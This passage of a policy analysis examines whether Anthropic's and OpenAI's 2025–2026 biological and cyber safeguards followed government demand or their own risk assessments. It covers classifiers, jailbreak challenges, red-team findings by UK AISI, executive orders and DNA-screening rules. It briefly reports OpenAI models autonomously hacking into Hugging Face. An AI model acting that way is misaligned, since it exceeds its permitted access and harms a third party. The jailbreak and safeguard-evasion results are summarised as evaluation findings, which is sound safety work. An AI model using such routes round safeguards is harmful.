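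Opus 4's result was below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That judgment was sensible with groups this small. If the ± 13 describes how much individual scores varied, the internet group's true average could easily be about four points higher or lower (13 / √9 ≈ 4.3), which alone puts the ratio anywhere from 2.1 to 3.0. If it describes the uncertainty in the average, the range is about 1.7 to 5.3.

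The upper threshold had a different problem. Anthropic treated a ratio of 5 or a raw increase of 0.8 as a sign of significant added risk. The internet group averaged 25%, so even a group that wrote perfect plans would have scored only four times as much, a difference of 0.75. If the raw increase means the difference between the two scores, no model could have reached either figure, and the trial could have raised suspicion about Opus 4 without being able to show that it crossed the threshold.

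None of this took place in a laboratory. In 2024 Anthropic had run a small pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift, but even the people without Claude did surprisingly well, which left the model little room to help. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier than many experts believe. A pilot with eight people and easy protocols is weak evidence for that, and equally weak evidence that a chatbot is no use in the laboratory. A laboratory trial with 153 participants came only after both companies had switched on their safeguards.

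That June, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) raised the broader concern that a test can measure knowledge of biology without measuring whether an amateur could develop a weapon. Anthropic similarly admits in its system card that it isn't sure how uplift in a trial translates into uplift in the world, and it relies on a probabilistic model for its best estimate.

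Anthropic's treatment of Claude Sonnet 4 is better evidence about motive than any of the scores. The company released it on the same day as Opus 4 but left it under ASL-2, because it scored 1.70 times as high as the internet group in the trial and stayed below the 80% line on both virology tasks. Anthropic faced the same officials with both models but applied the new safeguards only to the one with more worrying results, which is consistent with the assessed-risk explanation. Cost may also have influenced the choice, since Sonnet is cheaper and the extra computing would have taken a larger share of its price.

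Government help doesn't match the pattern of protection either, since Anthropic depended most on governments for the weapons that its new classifiers didn't yet cover. It ran no chemical tests of its own because it was prioritizing biology, and instead drew on analysis by UK AISI and its American counterpart. For nuclear and radiological risk, it relied on the NNSA.

### What Anthropic deployed, and at what cost

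The main addition was a set of real-time classifiers. To build them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold concerns all CBRN weapons.

After consulting Deloitte, SecureBio and others, Anthropic concluded that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which give an attacker reliable access throughout a project. The safeguards aren't meant to hide single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the supporting measures: slower monitors that check conversations afterwards, rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, contractors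 who search black markets for jailbreaks, and exemptions for vetted users. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. Because these guard against theft for any purpose, they are only partly an investment in biological safeguards.

Before release, the classifiers blocked every exchange from an internal biology trial and 99.7% of 10,000 examples that disguised harmful biological questions with known jailbreaks. The largest public challenge had tested earlier classifiers, which covered chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past those classifiers on the first of eight questions, four got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours of work. Anthropic cautioned that the production classifiers were smaller and might be weaker.

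Anthropic expected that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would exist on at most 10–20% of days. It can tolerate that much exposure to a mass-casualty risk only because it assumes that novices would need help for months and would keep losing access. The safeguard would be much less reassuring if a few days of answers were enough to write a usable plan, and Anthropic acknowledges some uncertainty about whether they would be. It also says that the underlying risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics".

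The extra computing and refusals that these safeguards cause are unusually well documented. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the version the company had developed by February 2025 increased computing by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, or about one query in 260. Anthropic described the extra computing for the version it put into production that May only as "moderate". Its next generation adds about 1% to computing, and *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper describing it, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, or one query in 2,000.

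These averages combine users with very different chances of triggering a biological classifier. Someone asking Claude to fix a spreadsheet will almost never trigger one, but a biologist may do so regularly. When Anthropic retrained a classifier to stop new jailbreaks, wrongful blocking on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. That result came from an experiment, not the deployed system, but it shows how quickly wrongful blocking can increase for the scientists the company most wants as customers.

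Anthropic accepted noticeable extra computing on its most expensive model, which is a strong sign that it believed the danger was real, or at least felt bound by its own framework. Once the extra computing had fallen to about 1%, keeping the classifiers running was weaker evidence of its motives.

### OpenAI's "High" designation in July 2025

OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses websites and runs code for the user. In the system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI said it would treat the product as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. A model meets that threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, though OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could.

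OpenAI instead argued that its previous models had been on the cusp of High, and that several later improvements, each of which looked minor by itself, could together take a model over the threshold. This is a sound answer to the problem of a moving baseline, but it also required OpenAI to choose, more or less by judgement, which small increase to count as crossing the threshold.

The test results gave OpenAI little help with its decision. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models. It scored higher than OpenAI's other models at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but still below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio found that it performed about as well as o3, which OpenAI had released in April, except on tasks that rewarded long searches. On ten hard biology questions of that kind, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged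 1.5. Seven outside specialists thought it could greatly help graduate students who already had laboratory experience, but they also found that it made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

The AI Lab Watch post *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards* asks why OpenAI didn't make the High designation sooner. It notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and that OpenAI never explained why this wouldn't amount to meaningful uplift. One possible reason for the delay is that a High designation obliges OpenAI to have strong safeguards in place before release, which gave the company an incentive to wait until they were ready. OpenAI had already been trying out early versions of these safeguards on o3.

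#### The novice trial

OpenAI's human trial seems at first to contradict Anthropic's. Contractors with technical backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes about dangerous biological agents, one with ordinary search tools and the other with those tools plus ChatGPT Agent. The average score on one subject was 44.7% without the model and 50.5% with it, and on the other it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with.

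OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, of at least 0.6 standard deviations, and found none. Tests of whether the effect was larger than that gave p-values of 0.95 and 0.99, which is reasonable evidence that it was smaller. A modest effect remains possible.

But the participants used a version of the product with its safeguards on, so OpenAI was measuring what a novice could get from the protected system. Anthropic had switched Claude's safeguards off and was measuring what the underlying model could do. OpenAI's participants also had an hour for each quiz instead of two days for a plan. The trial therefore supports OpenAI's claim that its safeguards worked, but provides very little evidence about whether the model needed them.

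#### The safeguards and their errors

OpenAI trained the model to refuse to help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed, actionable help with biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. It then added two layers of monitoring to all the product's traffic. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model determines whether each answer is safe to show. Automated systems and human reviewers ban users who seem to be seeking a weapon, and in extreme cases OpenAI may tell the police. The company was also building a trusted-access programme for vetted scientists.

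On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the content it should have stopped, but only 64.7% of its flags were correct. OpenAI said it accepted the false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous answers. Because the test set contained only hard cases, these figures don't show how often ordinary users were wrongly refused. OpenAI also doesn't appear to have published a figure for computing overhead to compare with Anthropic's 23.7%. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quoted an OpenAI executive in June as saying that the safeguards would need "near perfection". A monitor that misses about one hard case in six isn't close to that, though an attacker would also have to get past the model's training and avoid a ban.

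CAISI and UK AISI both tested prototypes of the system. UK AISI found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. In August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the company gave its new flagship model the same precautionary designation in nearly the same words. This extended the safeguards from a specialised product to the company's main one.

### The reasons the companies gave

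Anthropic gave readiness and practice as its reasons for switching on safeguards before it had to, and neither refers to a government. It argued more broadly for putting biology first because of the severity of the potential harm and falling material barriers. OpenAI also cited severity, which is why it uses biological tests to set the level for chemistry as well. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection is enough.

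Governments are far more prominent in OpenAI's account. In its post, OpenAI names CAISI, UK AISI and Los Alamos National Laboratory as partners, announces a biodefence summit for government researchers, and says it wants deeper partnerships with the United States and its allies. It recommends stronger synthesis screening that builds on "the recent Executive Order", apparently Trump's May order, and predicts that safety and security will be good business for new companies. OpenAI was clearly presenting biological safeguards to officials as responsible conduct, as the idea of political legibility would suggest, but this doesn't show that it built them because officials asked.

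The two companies also relied on many of the same specialists. SecureBio wrote tests for both and helped both work out how an attacker might use a model. Signature Science also worked with both. Gryphon Scientific helped write OpenAI's questions, and Deloitte, its new owner, graded Anthropic's trial. *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, which Teran wrote for NTI, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. NTI had been urging the White House to strengthen biological testing. Given this shared advice, it is unsurprising that the two competitors made nearly the same precautionary decision eight weeks apart.

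Other developers' frameworks are weaker evidence of motive. Google DeepMind and Meta both explain their choice of dangers by working back from severe outcomes, which is an argument from assessed risk. Google DeepMind mentions governments mainly as authorities to inform if a model becomes dangerous. But any company that signed the Seoul commitments and wrote its framework after May 2024 was responding to a government request, whatever reason it gives for including biology. Cohere also signed but left biology out without penalty, so the request was easy to resist.

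### OpenAI's Pentagon contract

OpenAI published its biology post on 18 June 2025. In *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*, Jackson (2025) thought it notable that the company had accepted a $200 million contract with the Defense Department the day before. She offered no evidence of a link beyond the dates.

The contract can't have prompted the safeguards. By 18 June OpenAI had already put early versions on several models and taken the plan to its board's safety committee, and it had specialists attacking the safeguards to find weaknesses. It later described "more than a year of efforts" on biological and chemical risk. But companies negotiate contracts of this size for some time before they are announced, so wanting to look reliable to the Pentagon could have encouraged some of that work.

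Publicity is a more plausible motive. OpenAI had just become a large defence contractor, so it had good reason to be seen taking a weapons risk seriously and could easily have chosen the date of the post accordingly. It could as easily have been preparing customers for ChatGPT Agent, which it released a month later and which would refuse more questions than earlier products. The dates alone can't distinguish these possibilities. That would take contract terms that required biological safeguards, or internal messages about the timing.

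### Rules in Europe and California

Just before the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the United States still had no binding rules on frontier AI. But Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models in Europe and are based in California, so they also had to consider other governments.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". An official code of practice explains how to comply, and CBRN weapons are one of four risks that every company following its safety chapter must consider. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, in 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risks, including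 help with making CBRN weapons.

| Date | Government | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft of the EU code names CBRN risks | |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | |
| 3 February 2025 | | Anthropic publishes its classifier research |
| 5 May 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14292 | |
| 22 May 2025 | | Anthropic activates ASL-3 |
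| 18 June 2025 | | OpenAI warns that its next models may reach High |
| 10 July 2025 | Final EU code appears | |
| 17 July 2025 | | OpenAI designates ChatGPT Agent as High |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties start to apply | |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |

No binding European or Californian duty applied when either company acted, but both companies could expect the European one. OpenAI made its designation a week after the final code was published and 16 days before the duties began. A company preparing to comply would have wanted its biological safeguards working by then. It was much less certain what California would do. In the week of OpenAI's June post, a group of experts reported that the evidence linking AI models to biological weapons had grown since March. At the same time, Jackson writes, Congress was considering a bill that would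 have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years.

European demand could therefore have replaced some of the demand that the US government had withdrawn, but it doesn't explain why biology came first. Under the code, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation have the same standing as biological risks, and neither company had comparable classifiers for all three in the summer of 2025.

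The table also shows a weakness in using 2025 as a test. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) appeared two weeks after Trump revoked the order, and by then testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype. Anthropic must have funded much of that research while Biden was president. Its 2023 framework had committed it to act when a model came near the threshold. Earlier demand could have influenced that commitment and so affected safeguards in 2025, whatever the new administration wanted. The fall in federal attention is therefore a better test of whether developers would still deploy an expensive safeguard, which they did, than of why they started building one.

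Anthropic also tried to revive government demand. In March 2025 it wrote to the White House science office urging immediate action on AI security, after its own tests found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at helping with parts of weapons development, according to Jackson. Anthropic was already working on this danger when it approached officials, as it had been in 2023.

### Developers in China

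Chinese developers train models of broadly similar ability under a different government. If American and British officials were the main reason developers built biological safeguards, we would expect Chinese companies to have built fewer of them.

The available evidence mostly suggests that Chinese developers have lagged in adopting such safeguards. None of the twelve frameworks in METR's 2025 comparison comes from a Chinese company, although Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, had signed the Seoul commitments. In July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI said its tests indicated that leading Chinese models lacked similar built-in protections. OpenAI competes with those companies and benefits when officials distrust their models, so its finding needs independent confirmation.

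Human trials don't show the same divide. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have run one. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI hadn't, but nor had Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI. The table appeared in the same month as OpenAI's quiz trial and doesn't include it. Five of the seven companies aren't Chinese, so even if nationality made no difference, there would be a 71% chance that the only company with a trial wasn't Chinese. The other American developers faced broadly the same officials as Anthropic, and most of them hadn't paid for a trial.

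Open release of weights is the largest confounding factor. Leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI's most important protections depend on keeping the model on servers they control. Even a Chinese company that cared a great deal about biological misuse would have no use for those protections on a downloadable model, although it could filter the training data. Meta, which operated under American officials, was also releasing open weights at the time.

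Chinese models were also usually somewhat behind the best American ones, so they may have reached a worrying level of biological ability later. Companies with less computing power have more reason to avoid a classifier that increases computing use by up to a quarter. Chinese developers may run tests that they don't publish, or don't publish in English.

The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 also warns that AI could help non-experts design, make and use biological weapons, in wording very close to that of Biden's executive order. Chinese companies had therefore heard the same concern from their own officials, but there was no testing body like UK AISI to follow it up. A fairer comparison would be to send the same harmless and harmful biological questions to chatbots that Chinese and American companies run on their own servers, where both can use a classifier.

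## Washington's turn to cyber risk in 2026

In the spring of 2026, hacking became the White House's main worry about AI. Developers introduced their first cyber safeguards before the president's order on the subject, and their biological restrictions were strict enough that summer for scientists to complain. If developers had been following official attention, they would have added cyber safeguards after officials asked for them and let their biological work slow down.

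| Date in 2026 | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI treats a model as "High" in cyber for the first time | |
| April | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners | |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | |
| 3 June | | The heads of four AI developers call for mandatory synthesis screening |
| July | OpenAI's models hack into the AI company Hugging Face | The White House issues a policy on high-risk life-science research |
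| August | The White House completes its testing framework | Anthropic loosens its restrictions, and the White House plans a biological initiative |
| September | OpenAI designates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cyber | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind step up their safeguards |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | The same accord also covers biosecurity |
| 5 November | | The White House issues its synthesis-screening policy |

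### The first cyber designation and the alarm over Mythos

On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* treated the model as High capability in cybersecurity, as a precaution. OpenAI had given ChatGPT Agent the same designation for biology nearly seven months earlier. Under its framework, OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a High model, so it had committed itself to protecting against cyber misuse four months before Trump's order.

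In April, Anthropic announced that selected partners would get its Mythos model first so that they could strengthen their defences before it became more widely available, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Politico (2026) reported that Mythos could find hidden software flaws and outpace the world's best hackers at certain tasks. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and limited it to a small group of security researchers and technology companies.

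Withholding a leading model from general sale probably costs a company far more than running a classifier. This complicates UK AISI's explanation that biological safeguards had advanced furthest partly because they inconvenience few customers. Programmers are among Anthropic's most important customers, but the company kept its best hacking model from most of them. A sceptic could reply that exclusivity is good publicity, especially when a company's customers worry about security.

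Dario Amodei visited the White House to discuss Mythos with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The White House also called technology companies to a meeting, partly because of Mythos, and sent some of them a list of technical and policy questions. Anthropic had similarly briefed officials about biological misuse in 2023, and in both years it had the evidence before the government did.

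Cairncross, a former chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee, took charge of the response. He had little experience in cybersecurity, but Politico reported that he got the assignment because Trump and Wiles trusted him and he was a skilled political operator. People who spoke to Politico thought his task was large and worried that the White House was falling behind. Cyber risk had a senior official with access to the president, while biosecurity had at times had no dedicated White House staff.

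The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the administration changed its attitude that spring, embracing the kind of oversight of unreleased models that it had once rejected. OpenAI had already briefed officials in 2025 that its models were approaching the High level in biology. That warning did not have the same effect, perhaps because it concerned what a model might later help a person do, whereas Mythos could already find flaws in existing software.

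### What Executive Order 14409 covers

The White House dropped an earlier draft in May, and on 2 June Trump signed a smaller order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Most of it concerns defending government and private computer systems, but Section 3 deals with frontier models.

Section 3 uses the term "covered frontier model" but does not define it in a way that a developer could apply. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share responsibility for developing a classified process to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop the process and set a threshold. A model is covered if the NSA director determines that it meets the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the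 president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

A threshold based on what a model can do targets risk more directly than the compute thresholds in Biden's order, which could cover a large but harmless model and miss a small but dangerous one. But because the new threshold is secret, a company has to ask the government whether its model meets it, whereas it could calculate its training compute itself. Secrecy may still be justified, because published tests can leak into training data and attackers could learn from a published threshold which abilities officials fear most.

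The order also directed officials to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select the "trusted partners" who would get early access.

The order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to the other trusted partners, who may receive it well before the public. CBS News described the period less specifically, as coming before the model's release. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 October and release it publicly on 1 December, the government could have it from the beginning of September, three months before the public. Because the period is "up to" 30 days, with no minimum, a developer could offer two days.

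The trusted-partner arrangement closely resembles Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had started about two months earlier. The government appears to have adopted the company's safeguard and given itself a role in running it.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those with any of several dangerous abilities, with temporary compute thresholds | Those with cyber abilities above a classified threshold |
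| What developers do | Report training plans, security measures and test results | May offer the government early access |
| Legal force | Mandatory reporting under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Biological weapons | In the definition, the list of tests to report and a separate section | Not mentioned |

Executive Order 14409 does not mention biology, chemical weapons or nuclear weapons. It comes closest to health when it includes rural hospitals among the organisations that should get better cyber defences. A model that gave excellent advice on biological weapons but was poor at hacking would therefore fall outside the framework. So would a specialised model trained on genetic sequences, however powerful, although Biden's order had set a special reporting threshold for such models.

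Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 9 July 2026, mentions that the administration had nevertheless required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The record contains no comparable case for biology. A company that knows the government may intervene has good reason to join a voluntary framework, so the order's legal wording probably understates the pressure to take part.

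The same briefing identifies several weaknesses in the order. Major developers might decline to participate, the threshold might be too narrow, 30 days might be too short to find the danger, and the order relies on existing budgets. The briefing describes the policy as continuing a shift from AI safety, meaning models that behave as people intend, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. Biological misuse doesn't fit neatly into either category, which may have made it easier to leave out.

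The order didn't name CAISI either, and gave its parent, NIST, only a consulting role. "CAISI's absence is hard to ignore," Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne, said in Axios' *AI+ Government*. A White House spokesperson replied that the president's AI agenda involved the whole of government. The order did not cancel the testing agreements that CAISI had renewed or signed in May, so its biological testing could continue. But it built the new framework around the NSA, whose strength is in cyber.

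### The unpublished framework

The White House met the 1 August deadline for its AI framework but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the framework was unclassified but its benchmarks and thresholds were classified. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article relaying Axios's reporting, adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. An official told Axios that the White House was not obliged to release a document just because it was unclassified.

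Companies wanted to know whether their next models would be covered and what they would have to do before release. On 4 August, Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, confirmed that the tests assessed offensive cyber ability. The framework was still private by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't tell whether officials added other dangers to the tests or how often developers have submitted models.

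On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the level above High. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get access to Astra's full cyber abilities. The designation came after the order, so it may reflect official pressure. But OpenAI's models had also autonomously hacked into Hugging Face in July, which would have given the company ample reason to tighten its controls even without official interest.

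On 29 September, the White House again included biological risk in its direct requests to developers. Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks companies to monitor their models during training and deployment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among the risks to monitor. The accord also asks companies to have an internal team check that the controls work, an outside auditor test them and an independent board committee oversee the arrangement.

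The accord creates no new legal duty. It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A developer that already ran biological classifiers could probably sign without changing them. Using an outside auditor would be more demanding for such a company, because OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly reported on the performance of their own safeguards.

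Responsibility for cyber policy kept moving between agencies. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted on 5 October that CISA was missing from the government's newest AI security project. Four months earlier, Trump's order had given CISA a part in about half of the tasks it set out, including the design of the voluntary framework. If official priorities drove investment directly, developers would have had trouble knowing which agency's priorities to follow.

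### What happened to biological safeguards

Anthropic's biological restrictions were unusually broad that summer. Its leading model, Fable, passes "most requests related to biology and chemistry" to Opus 4.8, an earlier model that Anthropic considers safer for those subjects, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a September Financial Times article in The Irish Times. The classifiers of 2025 had targeted only a narrow set of dangerous questions. The fallback also affects ordinary biology questions, though users still get an answer from a capable model.

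Sending biology questions to an older model is a simple safeguard and hard to evade, because the system only has to detect the topic, not assess whether the question is dangerous. But it also restricts people who pose no threat, such as a cancer researcher who pays for the best model and gets an older one even when nothing in the question could help anyone make a weapon.

Anthropic loosened the restrictions on Fable, its most powerful model, in August after private-sector researchers complained that they were too strict, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. This is the clearest reduction in a biological safeguard in 2026, but how much protection it gave up depends on which requests Anthropic let through. Returning only harmless questions to Fable would make the safeguard more precise with little loss of protection, while allowing laboratory troubleshooting would add more risk because the same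 advice can help a vaccine developer or an attacker. The fallback still covered most biology and chemistry requests in September, according to the Financial Times.

Anthropic applied the strict version of its restrictions while the White House was preoccupied with hacking, and relaxed them in the same month that officials were turning back to biology. The timing therefore doesn't suggest that it was responding to a lack of official interest. Customer pressure explains the change better. That is also a problem for the assessed-risk explanation, because a complaint from a paying scientist isn't evidence that a model has become less dangerous, though it may be evidence that the original restriction covered too much.

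By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were increasing their work on biological testing, access controls and other safeguards. All three ran trusted-access programmes for vetted users, monitored accounts for suspicious behaviour, and used outside evaluators such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio. The Irish Times links the increase to a growing belief among executives and biosecurity experts that biology might be the next field after cyber to need stronger protection.

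None of the three companies published a budget, so "stepping up" could mean anything from a few new evaluators to a large programme. The companies also gave these favourable accounts of themselves to a newspaper. Still, the reported increase is clear enough to reject the idea that cyber simply displaced biology. OpenAI's May 2026 framework also continued to cover CBRN risks, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

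Developers were asking the government for biological regulation as well. On 3 June, a day after Trump signed the cyber order, researchers, technologists and former officials published a letter calling for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders (text in GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organise the letter, reports in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers.

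A letter with so many prominent signatories must have taken some time to arrange, so it was almost certainly not a reply to an order signed the day before. It shows the heads of the main AI companies treating biology as urgent when the White House had just left it out of its main AI security policy. But signing required little of them, because screening laws put the work on companies that sell DNA, and an AI executive can support those laws without changing a model. The DNA manufacturers who signed were asking for a rule that would bind themselves and their competitors, which makes their support more telling.

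### Renewed federal interest in biology

Federal policy still covered biology, but officials were treating it mainly as a matter for laboratories. On 20 July the White House science office issued its policy on dangerous biological research, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office. The policy followed from Trump's May 2025 order on biological research and covers experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

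Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) emphasises the AI provisions, but these require little of model developers. The Congressional Research Service explains that the policy applies when researchers plan to use computer work as the basis for creating or modifying a dangerous biological agent in the laboratory. Designing an agent purely on a computer, or developing software that could design one, isn't prohibited unless the work involves a country or other entity of concern.

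In August the administration began bringing the AI companies back into the discussion. OpenAI gave the White House and half a dozen agencies a series of briefings on biological risk, a person familiar with the meetings told The Washington Post. The Philadelphia Inquirer cited a Politico report from the same month that the White House was launching an initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a top Department of Health and Human Services official.

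Having a cybersecurity office help run a biological initiative makes sense because the people with working relationships in the industry were now on the cyber side. The White House had already used that office to deal with the companies over Mythos, while much of its biosecurity staff had left. Official concern about AI's cyber abilities had created contacts and habits that officials could also use to address biological risks.

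Officials had several reasons to be interested. The newest models had continued to improve at advanced biological research. In August, *Science* published a study in which researchers used AI to engineer new viruses. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, so the experiment is a long way from a weapon, but it showed that AI-generated designs could work outside a computer. Microsoft researchers had earlier used AI to create digital variants of thousands of toxins that existing DNA-screening software missed, and then helped patch the software.

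Not all experts shared the same level of alarm. Crystal Grant of the Council on Strategic Risks told The Washington Post that the "ultimate fears are a ways out" and that there was time to prepare. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who had worked on pandemic response in Biden's White House, said scientists did not agree on how much risk AI adds in biology, though he considered both scientists and policymakers unprepared. Officials were therefore responding to a serious possibility, but they had no demonstration of it like the one Mythos had provided for cyber.

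### The November 2026 synthesis-screening policy

In a letter dated 24 June, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked the White House science office whether existing oversight of DNA synthesis was sufficient and whether it was considering tighter rules. On 5 November the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which replaces the 2024 framework.

Buyers with federal life-science funding must use certified suppliers, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains what that involves:

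- **Screening the sequence.** Suppliers must check every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with software that NIST has verified.
- **Checking the customer.** Suppliers must confirm that a buyer is legitimate and keep records for at least eight years.
- **Reporting.** The verified screening services report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report concerns they can't resolve.
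- **Controlling benchtop machines.** A laboratory machine that makes DNA must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- **Testing the system.** NIST will try to get around the screeners and suppliers to see whether they work.

A buyer who breaks the policy's rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. These penalties make the policy much stronger than the voluntary commitments AI developers have signed, though both aim to prevent biological misuse.

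*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises *Science* magazine's coverage and presents the policy as the first mandatory version of what had been voluntary, although Biden's framework had already made research funding conditional on using screened suppliers, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The larger change is in verification, because suppliers largely vouched for themselves under the earlier system and NIST will now test whether their screening works.

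Kevin Esvelt, who had consulted for OpenAI and Anthropic, welcomed the policy because it would make misuse harder. But he worried that someone could get around the minimum length for screening by splitting an order into smaller ones, and he noted that the policy covers only federally funded researchers. He hoped the policy would lead suppliers to screen every customer, which would hinder a capable person working alone. NTI thinks some suppliers may do that, but sees little reason for a company with only private customers to bear the cost.

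Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed to other gaps. The policy applies only in the United States, it covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in use, and scientists can modify an organism without ordering its DNA from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but doubted that NIST would receive enough money to do so much work in a short time. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so the policy won't be fully in force until October 2027. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every buyer and to have NIST test the screening software against AI-designed sequences.

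These duties fall on suppliers and their customers, so AI developers' own safeguards remain as voluntary as before. Better screening could even give a developer an argument for relaxing its classifiers, since a user who got dangerous advice would find it harder to act on. That argument is weak for now because of the gaps that Esvelt and Gronvall describe.

The June order and the November policy divide the problem differently from Biden's order. The White House now asks to see models before release because of cyber risk, while its enforceable duties for biology fall on buyers and sellers of the material. The division is reasonable because a model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, but someone still has to make a pathogen. It also means the year's strongest federal biosecurity measure does almost nothing to explain why Anthropic or OpenAI would pay for a biological classifier.

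### Demonstrated capability and official alarm

One reading of these events is that developers added cyber safeguards when their models became good enough at hacking to need them, and officials reacted to the same models afterwards. Another is that the models' improved hacking ability alarmed officials in Washington, and developers then invested in whatever would reassure them.

The order of events supports the first reading for the earliest cyber safeguards. OpenAI made its High designation in February. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, when it had an obvious reason to delay a wider release because its partners needed to repair their software. Executive Order 14409 came later and included an arrangement very similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic may well have anticipated official alarm, but it had a good reason to restrict the model anyway, since an attack carried out with Mythos would have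 harmed its customers and its reputation.

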